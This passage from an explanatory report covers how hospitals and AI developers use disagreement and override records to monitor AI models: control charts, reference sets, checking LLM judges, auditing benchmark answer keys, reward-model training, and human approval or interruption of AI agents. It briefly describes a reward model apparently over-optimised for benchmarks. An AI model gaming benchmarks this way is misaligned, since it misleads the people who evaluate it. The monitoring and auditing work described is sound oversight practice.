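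Few models go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases, so a real decline would probably be slower or smaller, and harder to notice. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, which may have confused some participants and warned others that something was wrong. Doctors at work would have more information about the patient, but also more distractions and less time.

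### Control charts

To use the override rate as an alarm, a hospital has to know how much the rate varies by chance. A *control chart* plots the rate at regular intervals between upper and lower limits. *P Chart*, an online statistics guide, sets the limits three standard deviations above and below the usual rate. The chart uses the funnel plot's formula, with *z* = 3 and weeks in place of reviewers. With a usual rate of 4% and 1,000 cases a week, the standard deviation is 0.62 percentage points and the limits are about 2.1% and 5.9%. The hospital should investigate any week with 59 or more overrides, or 21 or fewer.

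The lower limit is easy to neglect, but a week with only 20 overrides can mean either that the model is doing well or that reviewers have stopped reading its outputs. The usual rate has to come from a period that someone has checked against reference answers. Otherwise the hospital may build the chart around a model that was already faulty. If the rota or the mix of patients varies a lot from week to week, the limits need to be wider than the formula gives.

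This kind of chart detects sudden jumps well but small, lasting changes poorly. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, calculates that detecting a shift of one standard deviation takes 44 points on average. At that rate, the hospital would take about ten months to notice a rise from 4% to 4.6%. A *cumulative-sum chart* takes about ten weeks, because it adds up differences too small to be alarming on their own.

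Each week, the hospital works out how many standard deviations the rate is above normal, *y*, and subtracts an allowance of one half. It adds the result to a running total, which it never lets fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + *y* − 0.5)

The alarm goes off when the total passes 5. A second total, with the sign of *y* reversed, detects falls. Suppose reviewers make 47 overrides every week instead of the usual 40. The rate, 4.7%, stays well inside the ordinary limits. But 47 is 1.13 standard deviations above normal, so each week adds 0.63 to the total after the allowance is subtracted, and the total passes 5 in the eighth week. In a normal week, subtracting the allowance tends to bring the total back towards zero.

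An ordinary chart detects large jumps slightly faster than a running total, so running both makes sense. After repairing a model, the hospital can start the running total at 2.5 instead of zero in case the repair has failed. This cuts the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from about ten weeks to six, with only slightly more false alarms.

A standard control chart gives a false alarm about once every 370 points, or once every seven years with weekly data. But a hospital that kept a separate chart for each of 200 combinations of site, scanner and type of scan would get a false alarm about every two weeks, even if each combination had plenty of cases.

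Small groups make this worse. If the hospital divided its 1,000 weekly cases into 200 groups of five, the upper limit for each group would be about 30%, and two overrides in one group would exceed it. This would happen by chance about three times a week. The lower limit would be below zero, so the charts could never detect a fall.

The hospital could instead choose a few important groups in advance and plot each one once it has enough cases. It could also widen the limits. With limits at about 3.9 standard deviations, 200 charts of large groups would produce roughly one false alarm a year in total, but they would take longer to detect real changes.

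### Judging the same cases again

A control chart can show that the rate has changed, but not why. To find the cause, an organisation can keep a *reference set*, a fixed collection of cases that models and reviewers judge again at intervals. Each case should have a reference answer. Since the cases stay the same, any change in their judgements must come from the model, the reviewers or the conditions in which they work.

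| Comparison | Likely cause if the results differ |
|---|---|
| **Old and new model on the reference set** | The update |
| **The same model on the reference set and on recent cases** | A change in the patients or the images |
| **Blind reviewers on the reference set, then and now** | A change in the reviewers' skill or standards |
| **Reviewers who can see the same model's output, then and now** | Learning, inattention or a new screen |
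| **Reviewers applying the old rule and the new one** | The policy |

Suppose the hospital installs a new version of its model and the override rate falls from 4% to 2%. The vendor says the new version is more accurate. The hospital has a reference set of 1,000 cases and obtains reference answers for another 1,000 recent ones.

| Test | Errors in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| **Old model, reference set** | 40 |
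| **New model, reference set** | 38 |
| **New model, recent cases** | 39 |
| **Blind reviewers, reference set, before the update** | 30 |
| **Blind reviewers, reference set, after the update** | 31 |

The new model is hardly better than the old one, the recent cases are no easier, and the reviewers are as good as before when they work alone. The remaining explanation is a change in how they use the model's output. Before the update, the hospital had secretly put the reference set into the ordinary queue with the old model's outputs attached. It now does the same with the new model's outputs.

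Before the update, reviewers overrode 40 of the model's outputs, correcting 30 of its 40 errors and wrongly changing 10 correct outputs. Their final answers contained 20 errors, 10 that they failed to correct and 10 that they introduced. Now they override 20 outputs, correcting 14 of 38 errors and wrongly changing six correct outputs. The override rate has halved, but their final answers contain 30 errors, 50% more than before.

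The hospital then discovers that the new version came with a new screen, which fills in the model's answer for the reviewer. The hospital gives the old screen back to a random half of the reviewers. If they start catching errors again and their colleagues don't, the new screen is the cause. If neither group improves, the hospital should look at workload and at how much the reviewers have come to trust the model.

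Someone should also read the cases on which the old and new models differ. Two models with similar error counts, such as 40 and 38, could be wrong about entirely different patients, and the new model's errors might be more dangerous.

A reference set alone would not have revealed the mammography problem, because the upgrade changed only new images and the AI would have done as well as ever on the old ones. Of these tests, only the comparison with recent cases would have caught the fault, but it takes the most work because those cases need new reference answers.

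Reviewers may also remember striking cases, so it is better to leave a long gap between readings and replace part of the set each time. The developer must not train the model on the set, or the results will overstate how well the model performs. The hospital should also save the old model's outputs, because the vendor may withdraw that version before anyone compares it with the new one.

### The Royal College of Radiologists' advice

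The Royal College of Radiologists recommends that departments put a named person in charge of monitoring and keep an inventory of their AI tools, with the current software version and its installation date. It advises them to track how often the AI and the radiologists disagree, assess the effect on patients and regularly audit the AI's outputs against a reference standard. The College prefers pathology results or the patient's final outcome as the standard, but accepts a radiologist's report or follow-up imaging. Departments should also compare results across scanners, watch for changes in their patient population and be especially careful after any update to the AI or the imaging equipment.

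The guidance describes an example audit of a tool that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The department first runs the tool without showing doctors its results, and counts the cases it found that radiologists missed. It repeats the audit once doctors can see the results, and then periodically, to detect changes in either the AI or the people using it. If the only aim is to detect a change, the department may not need to adjudicate every case, provided it uses the same method each time. This shortcut is sensible as long as someone occasionally adjudicates a sample to catch opposite changes that cancel each other out.

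In another example, the disagreement rate for collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests that this could prompt a review of the affected cases and closer monitoring until the department understands the cause. With 100 cases in each audit, a rise from three disagreements to eight could easily be due to chance, but with 1,000 cases in each, a rise from 30 to 80 almost certainly would not be.

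The guidance gives a rising disagreement rate as a possible trigger for action but does not mention a falling one. The fall from 30% to 12% in the lung study would not have set off that trigger, although it may have meant that radiologists were checking less. A department that follows the guidance should add its own lower limit for the disagreement rate.

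## Disagreement records in the evaluation and training of AI

A hospital can check a diagnostic program against biopsies or follow-up scans. Developers of language models often need grades for thousands of answers that no later result will confirm or refute, and many use an *LLM judge*, a large language model that grades or labels the outputs of other models or people. To check the judge, people label a sample of the same outputs, and someone studies the cases where their labels differ from the judge's.

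### Checking an LLM judge

*EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how AI systems that act in the physical world recognise and respond to danger, follows the usual procedure. Two experts separately marked 400 answers as pass or fail, then resolved their disagreements to reach a consensus. The researchers compared several language models with that consensus, and GPT-5 matched it best.

Such studies often compare the judge's agreement with the consensus to the experts' initial agreement with each other, which favors the judge. Suppose each expert is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. The experts will agree on 82% of the answers. A judge that is also right 90% of the time will match a perfect consensus on 90%, so it will look better than the experts even though it is equally accurate.

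The next step is to read the disagreements and sort them. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), an AI judge and human labellers disagreed on 112 of 900 texts. The judge marked 58 texts as hateful that people had marked as harmless. Either the judge was too strict or the labellers had overlooked some hate, and only reading the texts can show which. The judge also missed hate in 19 texts that people had marked as hateful. For another 33, people chose "not applicable" and the judge chose "non-hate". A clearer definition of "not applicable" might remove most of those 33 disagreements.

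Sorting disagreements by category can also reveal a failure that doesn't show in the average. *From Repetition to Recognition* (2026) used language models to identify disinformation narratives in groups of texts. On the main question, the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But in one test, a panel of eight model personas recognised at most 26% of the groups that people had marked as off-topic, however few votes the panel required.

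Knowing where people disagree among themselves also helps in interpreting their disagreements with an AI judge. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) tested two AI judges on 320 human labels describing how AI models respond when a user contradicts them. Each judge matched about 82% of the labels, and both did worst on the question of what happened to the disputed claim. The two human annotators also agreed least on that question, so its definition probably needs work. If people agree and the judge misapplies a clear rule, the judge's instructions need correcting, but if the people made the mistake, the label needs correcting.

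### Tuning the judge to the sample

After a few rounds of corrections, the judge may match the sample well just because someone wrote its instructions to fit those examples. Suppose a team tries 20 sets of instructions on 100 labelled answers, and each set would be right 85% of the time in the long run. If their errors were unrelated, the best set would score about 92% by luck. Similar instructions tend to fail on the same answers, so luck usually raises the best score by less than this, but that score will still be too high.

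The remedy is a *held-out set*, a group of labelled examples that nobody looks at while revising the judge. The team tests the finished judge on it once. A score of 85% on 200 examples has a margin of error of about five percentage points. If the team then reads the errors and edits the instructions again, it needs new examples for the next test.

A model can also pick up shortcuts by itself if its instructions include examples. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. When the models saw some of the researchers' past preferences, the models' explanations often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. The examples improved only some models' scores on new proposals.

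### An error analysis of 908 judgements

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recorded much more than an agreement score. They split the peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into single criticisms, some written by people and some by AI. Scientists from the relevant fields rated whether each criticism was correct, how significant it was and whether it came with enough evidence. A second scientist also rated the 908 criticisms of 27 of the papers, and GPT-5.4 then rated the same 908.

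GPT-5.4 agreed with the first scientist on whether a criticism was correct 82.0% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the second scientist. On significance, the figures were 56.9% and 59.9%. By these measures, GPT-5.4 was nearly as good a judge as another scientist. Kim and colleagues then read every disagreement between GPT-5.4 and the first scientist and identified seven recurring patterns. The error counts below cover criticisms on which both scientists agreed.

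| Pattern | What GPT-5.4 did | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Partial evidence** | Dismissed a valid criticism because the paper answered part of it | 41 |
| **Technical detail** | Accepted a false criticism that sounded precise | 13 |
| **Significance** | Rated a valid criticism as too minor or too serious | 56 |
| **Demand for proof** | Wanted a full argument where scientists accepted a pointer to a gap | 13 |
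| **Double standard** | Treated criticisms written by people more strictly than those written by AI | 29 of the 41 wrong dismissals were of human criticisms; 10 of the 13 wrong acceptances were of AI criticisms |
| **Predicting experts** | Expected the scientists to agree when they differed, or the reverse | 80 read |
| **Anchoring** | Carried its view of one criticism over to later ones | No count |

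In one case of partial evidence, a peer reviewer asked for sample sizes to appear in a consistent place, and GPT-5.4 dismissed the request because the paper usually gave them somewhere. In a case of anchoring, it concluded that a peer reviewer had read the wrong paper, then rejected that reviewer's other comments, including valid ones.

These patterns suggest fixes that a score of 82% alone could not. The judge could check each claim in a criticism separately, or rate each criticism in a new conversation instead of rating all of a paper's criticisms in one. Either fix would need to be tested on new criticisms, because Kim and colleagues have already studied the errors in these 908.

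The count of errors may be incomplete. When three judges split on a yes-or-no question, exactly two of the three pairs disagree. The published agreement rates for each pair among GPT-5.4 and the two scientists therefore imply that GPT-5.4 contradicted both scientists on correctness about 97 times, but the analysis counts 54.

Kim and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges. The three models agreed with each other on significance ratings 85% to 89% of the time, but with individual scientists only 54% to 65% of the time. Agreement within a panel of these models would make its ratings look more certain, but they would not be much closer to the scientists' views than a single model's ratings.

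An imperfect judge can still produce useful totals if its error rates are known. Kim and colleagues wanted to know how often two reviews of a paper made the same criticism, but there were 65,704 pairs of criticisms to compare. They tested a GPT-5.4 judge on 164 pairs labelled by hand. It recognised 87.1% of the matching pairs (its sensitivity, *Se*) and 96.8% of the others (its specificity, *Sp*). If the judge calls a share *q* of all pairs matches, the estimated true share is

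(*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

For two human reviewers, the corrected estimate was that 3.4% of pairs matched. At that rate, the judge would call about 6% of pairs matches, and half of those calls would be wrong. The correction is also sensitive to the small labelled sample. If the judge's true specificity were 95%, the same 6% would imply that only 1.3% of pairs matched.

### Blind and open checks

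The scientists rated the criticisms without seeing GPT-5.4's ratings. In *HOLogicBench* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the reviewer did not judge independently of the AI. GPT-6 Astra looked for reasoning errors in 320 answers to logic problems about rules and policies, and the reviewer then checked 64 of its annotations with the annotations visible. The reviewer fully agreed with 46, partly agreed with 18 and rejected none.

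In 54 of the 64 cases (84.4%), the reviewer and GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall verdict on whether the fault lay with the model, the task or the scoring, or whether there was no fault. Wu and colleagues state that this rate measures agreement with the annotations rather than their accuracy. Automation bias may have raised the rate.

*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) audits 1,507 cybersecurity tasks for faulty materials. Two rounds of auditing by language models agreed on 1,400 tasks, and experts adjudicated the other 107. The researchers then sampled 90 of the agreed tasks, oversampling those the models had marked as faulty. Two people reviewed each task blind, without seeing the models' labels or reports, and the review overturned two labels. Weighted for the uneven sampling, this result suggests that about 12 of the 1,400 labels are wrong. The true number could be higher,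 because groups with no errors in the sample may still contain some.

### Finding wrong labels

The same comparison can expose mistakes in the human labels. *The record is part of the task* (Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues, 2026) studied maintenance, safety and recall records. One model in the study read technicians' reports on faulty cockpit displays at GE Aerospace and predicted which assemblies the workshop had replaced. The label came from a separate log of parts transactions. In an early test, the prediction and the label differed in 168 cases, and GE engineers audited all of them with an academic researcher.

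They attributed 35 of the 168 cases to the model. In seven others, the fault did not fit any of the available labels. In the remaining 126 (75%), they judged that the prediction was correct according to the technician's report but conflicted with the parts log. That share stays between 74.1% and 77.8% however one treats six cases later dropped from the data.

These percentages measure how often two workshop records conflicted, and a conflict does not prove that a label was wrong. In 61 of the 126 cases, the technician reported a faulty part but the log showed no matching part issued. The workshop may have repaired the part instead of replacing it, or replaced it without logging the replacement. The auditors could also see the model's prediction, which may have biased them towards it. They did not audit any cases where the model and the log agreed.

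Ihshaish and colleagues also tested how to choose cases when there is time to review only a few. They used NASA aviation safety reports and two models, one that read the original account and one that read an analyst's short summary. They compared two ways of finding the summary model's errors: reviewing the reports on which the models differed, or reviewing those on which the summary model was least confident.

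| Share of reports reviewed | Errors found, disagreements first | Errors found, least confident first |
|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 25% | 20% |
| **11%** | 44% | 38% |
| **20%** | 65% | 59% |
| **30%** | 78% | 74% |

Reviewing 11% of the reports at random would find about 11% of the errors, so both rankings help a great deal, and ranking by disagreement helps slightly more. The test used equal numbers of aircraft problems and other reports, unlike a real queue. It also counted any label that differed from the analyst's as an error, and the same analyst had written the summary.

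### Wrong answer keys in AI benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of questions for comparing AI models, and errors in its answer key can remain for years. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) looks for these errors using 114 models' answers to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. On a sound question, stronger models should match the key more often than weaker ones, so if they match it less often, the key is probably wrong.

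Land and Bikel describe the probability that a model matches the key by the formula

*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A very weak model matches the key with probability *c*, and a very strong one with probability *d*. For each question, they fit the curve once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0, and flag the question if the second curve fits the answers better.

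This flagged 874 questions, of which 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, excluding subjective ones, 95% had wrong keys. In one case, the answer marked as best was a guide to Japanese business etiquette that told readers to expect women to take the lead in meetings. However, GPT-5.4 supplied the verdicts by combining the judgements of several strong models, so the audit could miss mistakes that strong models share.

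A simpler rule did much worse on cybersecurity questions. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged a question if at least half the models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the key. When 998 of these questions were checked against cited sources, the key was wrong in 238 and correct in 653. In another 16, both the key and the models were wrong, and 91 remained uncertain. The two methods are hard to compare because the benchmarks are different, but a simple majority will also flag questions that are merely hard.

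The largest corrections come from physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to audit six benchmarks. On four, the physicists examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. In the three of those four that draw on public exercises and exams, they traced 148 of 152 apparent failures to the question, the answer key or the grading program, and the other four to the model. One grading program gave no credit for the answer *P*/(3√6) because the key had the same quantity in a different form, (√6/18)*P*.

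After the audit's corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE-Physics, a set of expert-written questions, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. These scores are equivalent to about 95 correct answers out of 202 before the audit and 91 out of 116 after it, so the rise came from removing 86 questions. On another benchmark, PRISM-Physics, the score rose from 13 out of 100 to the equivalent of 70 out of 74, mostly because of better grading.

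Removing flawed questions is reasonable, but on these four benchmarks the physicists looked for flaws only where the model had failed, so they missed any wrong answer key that the model matched. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) has the same limitation. Its adjudicators examined labels that conflicted with at least one of two language models, and both models' accuracy rose under the new labels. The FDA's warning about medical tests applies here, since correcting only the disagreements tends to raise agreement. A fairer audit would also check a random sample of questions that the model passed.

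*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of database questions which found that correcting the questions and answers could change how competing methods ranked. Recording errors can also hide disagreements between models and the answer key. During the work for *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), which concerns models that interpret images, a software bug copied answers from the key into the models' recorded answers. As a result, the models appeared to contradict the key unanimously on 12 questions instead of 134.

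### Disagreements as training data

Developers can also use disagreement records to retrain a model. With a classifier, which assigns each case to a category, they add the disputed cases to its training data with the reference answers attached. With a language model, they often train a *reward model*, which scores answers according to how much people are expected to like them. If answers A and B have scores *r*_A and *r*_B, a common formula for the probability that a person prefers A is

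1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

Training adjusts the scores so that they give a higher probability of winning to the answers people preferred. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. An override supplies a ready-made pair of answers for this training, such as a support worker's edited reply and the AI's original draft.

The reviewer's version may be worse than the AI's. In the later trial at Penda Health, experts judged most of the clinicians' departures from the AI's advice unjustified, so a model trained to imitate all of them would have learned many mistakes. Occasional slips matter less than consistent mistakes, because slips partly cancel out over many examples. Land and Bikel note that ambiguous questions may be acceptable for training for this reason, though they make poor test questions.

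LLM judges make consistent mistakes too. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) used one to label training data for programs that detect false statements by language models. The judge agreed with human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 test answers, after the researchers discarded 147 others whose verdict changed on a second check. It missed fewer than 1% of the wrong answers but rejected 8.5% of the correct ones, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. A detector trained on such labels could learn to treat caution as a sign of falsehood.

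One way to detect this kind of learning is to check whether a model repeats mistakes it should have no reason to make. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with answer keys suspected to be wrong 78% of the time, while similar models did so 38% of the time. Its training data may have included the benchmark questions, or its developers may have optimised it too closely for benchmarks like these. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) applies the same idea to speech recognition by measuring how often a model reproduces errors in the official transcript instead of writing what the speaker said.

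After retraining, a model will usually disagree less with the people whose answers it learned from, whether or not those answers were right. Any mistakes it has copied from them no longer appear in the record as disagreements. Developers should therefore train on adjudicated cases where they can, and include some cases on which the reviewer and the model agreed as well as disputed ones. They should test the new version on cases kept out of training, using reference answers that do not come from the same reviewers.

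### When the model may be the better judge

Several studies have found that the human labels used to grade models contain many errors. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) compared people and language models at marking errors in automatically written text. When the researchers re-examined 108 of the human annotations, they accepted only 45.3% as correct, about the same share as for the models. Scoring the models by their agreement with the human annotations would have counted most of the differences as model errors.

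Treating an AI's finding as a false alarm because no human reviewer made it can be just as misleading. In Kim and colleagues' study, about 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews of the same paper, and the scientists judged 82% of these to be correct.

These studies could credit the models because someone re-examined the evidence. This is much harder with questions of judgement, such as which research is worth doing. In TASTE, ten AI safety researchers scored proposals written by a language model, discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After the discussion, agreement was 68% among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence.

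The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. About 17% of the disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal and 9% because someone did not know about earlier work, both of which a conversation can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty or feasibility differently.

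For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. This estimate draws each proposal's score from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who supplied the label. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the preferences, and almost all the other models performed close to chance.

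Errors in the labels are unlikely to explain that gap. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and researchers identify it independently and with equal accuracy. If they agree 77% of the time, each is right about 87% of the time, so a perfect judge would score about 87% on the benchmark. A model that scored 60% would be right about 64% of the time. With only 92 pairs, Fable 5's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, but even a score of 70% would be below the researchers'.

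The same calculation shows a limit of treating human preferences as the correct answers. A model that was always right would be marked wrong 13% of the time, each time because a researcher had made a mistake. To recognise such a model, someone would have to carry out some of the disputed projects and see which produced useful results. Even then, a single result might owe more to luck or to the team than to the quality of the proposal.

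### Approving and interrupting AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as file editors and payment systems, produce a similar record. Some agents ask permission before each action. If a person refuses, the refusal is an override, so the *rejection rate* is an override rate. Other agents work without asking while a person watches and can interrupt. An *interruption rate* should be calculated only from actions that someone watched.

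As with other override rates, a careful user and a careless one can have the same rejection rate but let through very different numbers of harmful actions. The rate may also rise when a user gives blanket permission for routine actions, because the remaining requests are riskier on average. A higher rejection rate therefore does not necessarily mean that the agent has got worse.

A refusal does not prove that the agent was wrong either. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a person and a language model each decided which permissions an agent should have for 60 workplace tasks. They differed on 20. A later review found the person wrong in ten cases and the model wrong in eight, and left the other two unresolved. When they disagreed about how sensitive the data were, the person was right in 17 of 24 cases.

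An organisation could test whether people are supervising an agent effectively by seeding harmful requests in a test environment. It should also review a random sample of the real actions people approved, including any covered by blanket permission. When someone interrupts an agent, the log should record the action the agent was about to take, since otherwise nobody can tell later whether the interruption prevented harm.

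## Incentives, liability and the rules on keeping records

People who know that someone is recording their disagreements may disagree less often. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, looked for this effect in five radiologists. The radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI the first time. In later sessions they saw supposed AI results that the researchers had made up, 12 of the 90 deliberately wrong. The researchers told them before one session that the AI results would be kept on file, and before another that they would be deleted.

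| Errors on the 12 manipulated cases | No AI | Wrong result, to be deleted | Wrong result, to be kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Healthy patients sent for a scan (8 cases)** | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| **Cancers missed (4 cases)** | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

Seeing a wrong result caused most of the additional errors. Keeping the result on file raised false alarms by another 5.5 percentage points, or about two readings out of 40, and the increase in missed cancers could easily be due to chance. The effect may be larger at work, because the radiologists knew that nobody could sue them over the study, but a study of five people is weak evidence either way.

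### When only disagreement needs a reason

Disagreeing with a system can also take more effort than agreeing with it. The UK Home Office uses Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend action on immigration cases. In November 2024 The Guardian described the program's training manuals, which the campaign group Privacy International had obtained. Officials had to write an explanation and tick boxes for the reasons when they rejected a recommendation, but to accept one they clicked a button and confirmed that the case was up to date on other systems. Campaigners argued that this encouraged rubber-stamping, while the Home Office said that a person remained responsible for each decision.

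Privacy International took the matter to the UK's data-protection regulator in August 2025 (*ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, 2025). The manuals show that rejecting a recommendation took more work than accepting it, but not how often officials accepted recommendations they doubted.

A little algebra shows how the extra work affects the record. Suppose a reviewer thinks the model is wrong with probability *p*. Accepting a wrong output would cause the reviewer an amount of trouble *A*, overriding a correct one would cause *O*, and writing the explanation takes effort *c*. A reviewer who only wanted to avoid trouble would override if *pA* were greater than (1 − *p*)*O* + *c*, which means if

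*p* > (*O* + *c*) / (*A* + *O*)

Suppose a reviewer faces a 10-point penalty for wrongly agreeing with the model or wrongly overriding it. If overrides need no explanation, the reviewer overrides whenever the model is more likely to be wrong than right. If having to write an explanation counts as a 2-point penalty, the reviewer overrides only when more than 60% sure that the model is wrong. Most reviewers also care about the person whose case it is, but having to explain an override still makes them more likely to agree with the model, and they don't log their weaker doubts.

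If reviewers no longer had to give a reason for disagreeing, agreeing and disagreeing would be equally easy, but auditors would lose the comments that have exposed broken alerts. The organisation could instead ask for reasons for some agreements. Asking about one agreement in ten removes only a tenth of the difference in effort, so the main benefit is showing auditors whether reviewers can explain what they accept.

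A better way to equalise the effort is to choose the cases before the reviewer answers and ask for a reason whichever answer they give. The effort *c* then applies to both answers and drops out of the formula. The drawback is fewer reasons for overrides. If the system picks one case in five from 1,000 cases with 40 overrides, it will collect about eight reasons for overrides and 192 for agreements. An optional comment box on the other cases would recover some of the lost detail.

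### Scoring staff on agreement

An employer can put much more pressure on staff by making agreement a target. Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, investigated NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary whose algorithm predicted how long patients would need care after an illness or injury. It predicted 16.6 days for Walter, a woman in a nursing home. Two days before her insurer stopped paying, a NaviHealth medical director cited that figure and asserted that she had recovered too much to meet Medicare's criteria.

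STAT reported in November 2023 that NaviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. Former employees said that workers who missed the target could be disciplined or fired, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. UnitedHealth had described the algorithm as a guide.

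A target like this makes the record useless as evidence about the model. If staff end a patient's care on the predicted date, the actual stay will match the prediction, and the algorithm will look accurate however badly it estimated the patient's needs. An auditor could not rely on the length of the stay and would have to ask an independent clinician how much care each patient needed.

Rewarding reviewers for agreeing with a model can also favor the less accurate ones. Suppose a model is wrong in 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. One reviewer accepts every output, leaving 50 errors. Another corrects 40 of the errors but wrongly changes 10 correct outputs, leaving 20. The second reviewer is more accurate but has 50 recorded disagreements, so the incentive favors the first.

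| | Matches the model | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts everything** | 100% | 95% |
| **Overrides 50 outputs** | 95% | 98% |

Ranking the two reviewers by agreement with the AI would put the worse one first. Scoring them on adjudicated accuracy is safer, but the adjudicator must also check some agreements. If only disputed cases count, the first reviewer has no recorded errors and the second has 10. A random sample of 100 agreements from each reviewer would contain about five errors by the first and one by the second. Judging a single employee would require larger samples.

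Hartford HealthCare, a hospital group in Connecticut, also compares staff estimates with an algorithm's predictions of how long patients will stay. According to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026), a difference between the physician's expected discharge date and the AI's leads to a discussion of what might be delaying the patient. Hartford also wants shorter stays, and the tool is meant to make staff more accountable for the planned date, so a physician could still feel pressure. But a physician who explains the difference gives the hospital useful information, such as that the patient has no one to look after them at home.

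One way to protect such discussions is to separate learning from discipline. The people who look for faults in the model would see the disagreements without names, and managers could not use a single disagreement in a performance review. The organisation would publish in advance the grounds on which an investigator may identify someone, such as a pattern that independent adjudication has confirmed. Evidence of a bribe or a falsified record would always be sufficient grounds.

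The main objection is that people ignore records that have no consequences. The doctors at the two Saudi hospitals who typed nonsense into the comment box may have expected nobody to read it. The 2011 US guidance on bank models, in the version the FDIC adopted, says that "effective challenge", meaning informed criticism of a model that leads to changes, depends on incentives and competence. It can fail if the critics lack the influence to get problems fixed. The guidance also warns that users are less likely to challenge results that benefit them. For example, a loan officer paid by the number of loans has an incentive to dispute the model's refusals but not an approval that looks too generous.

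This is a good argument for consequences, but they need not fall on the reviewer who disagreed. Rules could require the team responsible for the model to respond to each reported fault by a fixed date, and a senior manager to explain any that remain open. Reviewers would then see that an override can change something. Reviewers should face consequences too, but only after someone has established that they were careless or dishonest.

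### How jurors judge a radiologist who overruled AI

An employer can promise not to punish a disagreement, but that promise does not bind a court. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes an experiment in which Bernstein and other researchers asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors. In one invented case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who died after a delay in treatment.

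The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of the facts. One version did not mention AI. In the others, AI had either found the abnormality or missed it, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. The results for the brain bleed included these:

| What participants read | Sided with the patient suing |
|---|---|
| **No mention of AI** | Just over 56% |
| **AI also missed the bleed** | 50% |
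| **AI found the bleed** | Nearly 75% |
| **AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned its error rate** | About 33% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but was much more likely to lose the case if AI had found the bleed. Part of that increase is reasonable, because the AI's detection is evidence that the bleed was visible. However, jurors do not see the many times when overruling the software was right, because a patient is unlikely to sue when a radiologist correctly dismisses a false alarm. On the disputed X-rays in the English lung-cancer trial, about four in five of the software's nodule marks were false.

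The error rate in the last row was the *false omission rate*, the share of the AI's negative results that are wrong. It is unclear why disclosing this rate helped a radiologist who agreed with the AI, since agreement with a fallible program is a weaker defence. Participants may have reasoned that a bleed must be hard to see if even a generally reliable program missed it. Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to treat AI as magic until they learn that it makes mistakes. He also said that knowing this made them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted the AI.

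A later experiment suggests that the way a radiologist works also affects whether people blame them for a missed diagnosis. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a study of 282 people who read about another missed brain bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% blamed the radiologist who had looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked twice. A log with the time of each reading could therefore help a careful radiologist in court. But a second reading takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons for buying the software.

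These studies asked Americans about missed findings. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested a treatment decision in two countries. Its analysis covered 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than on a jury.

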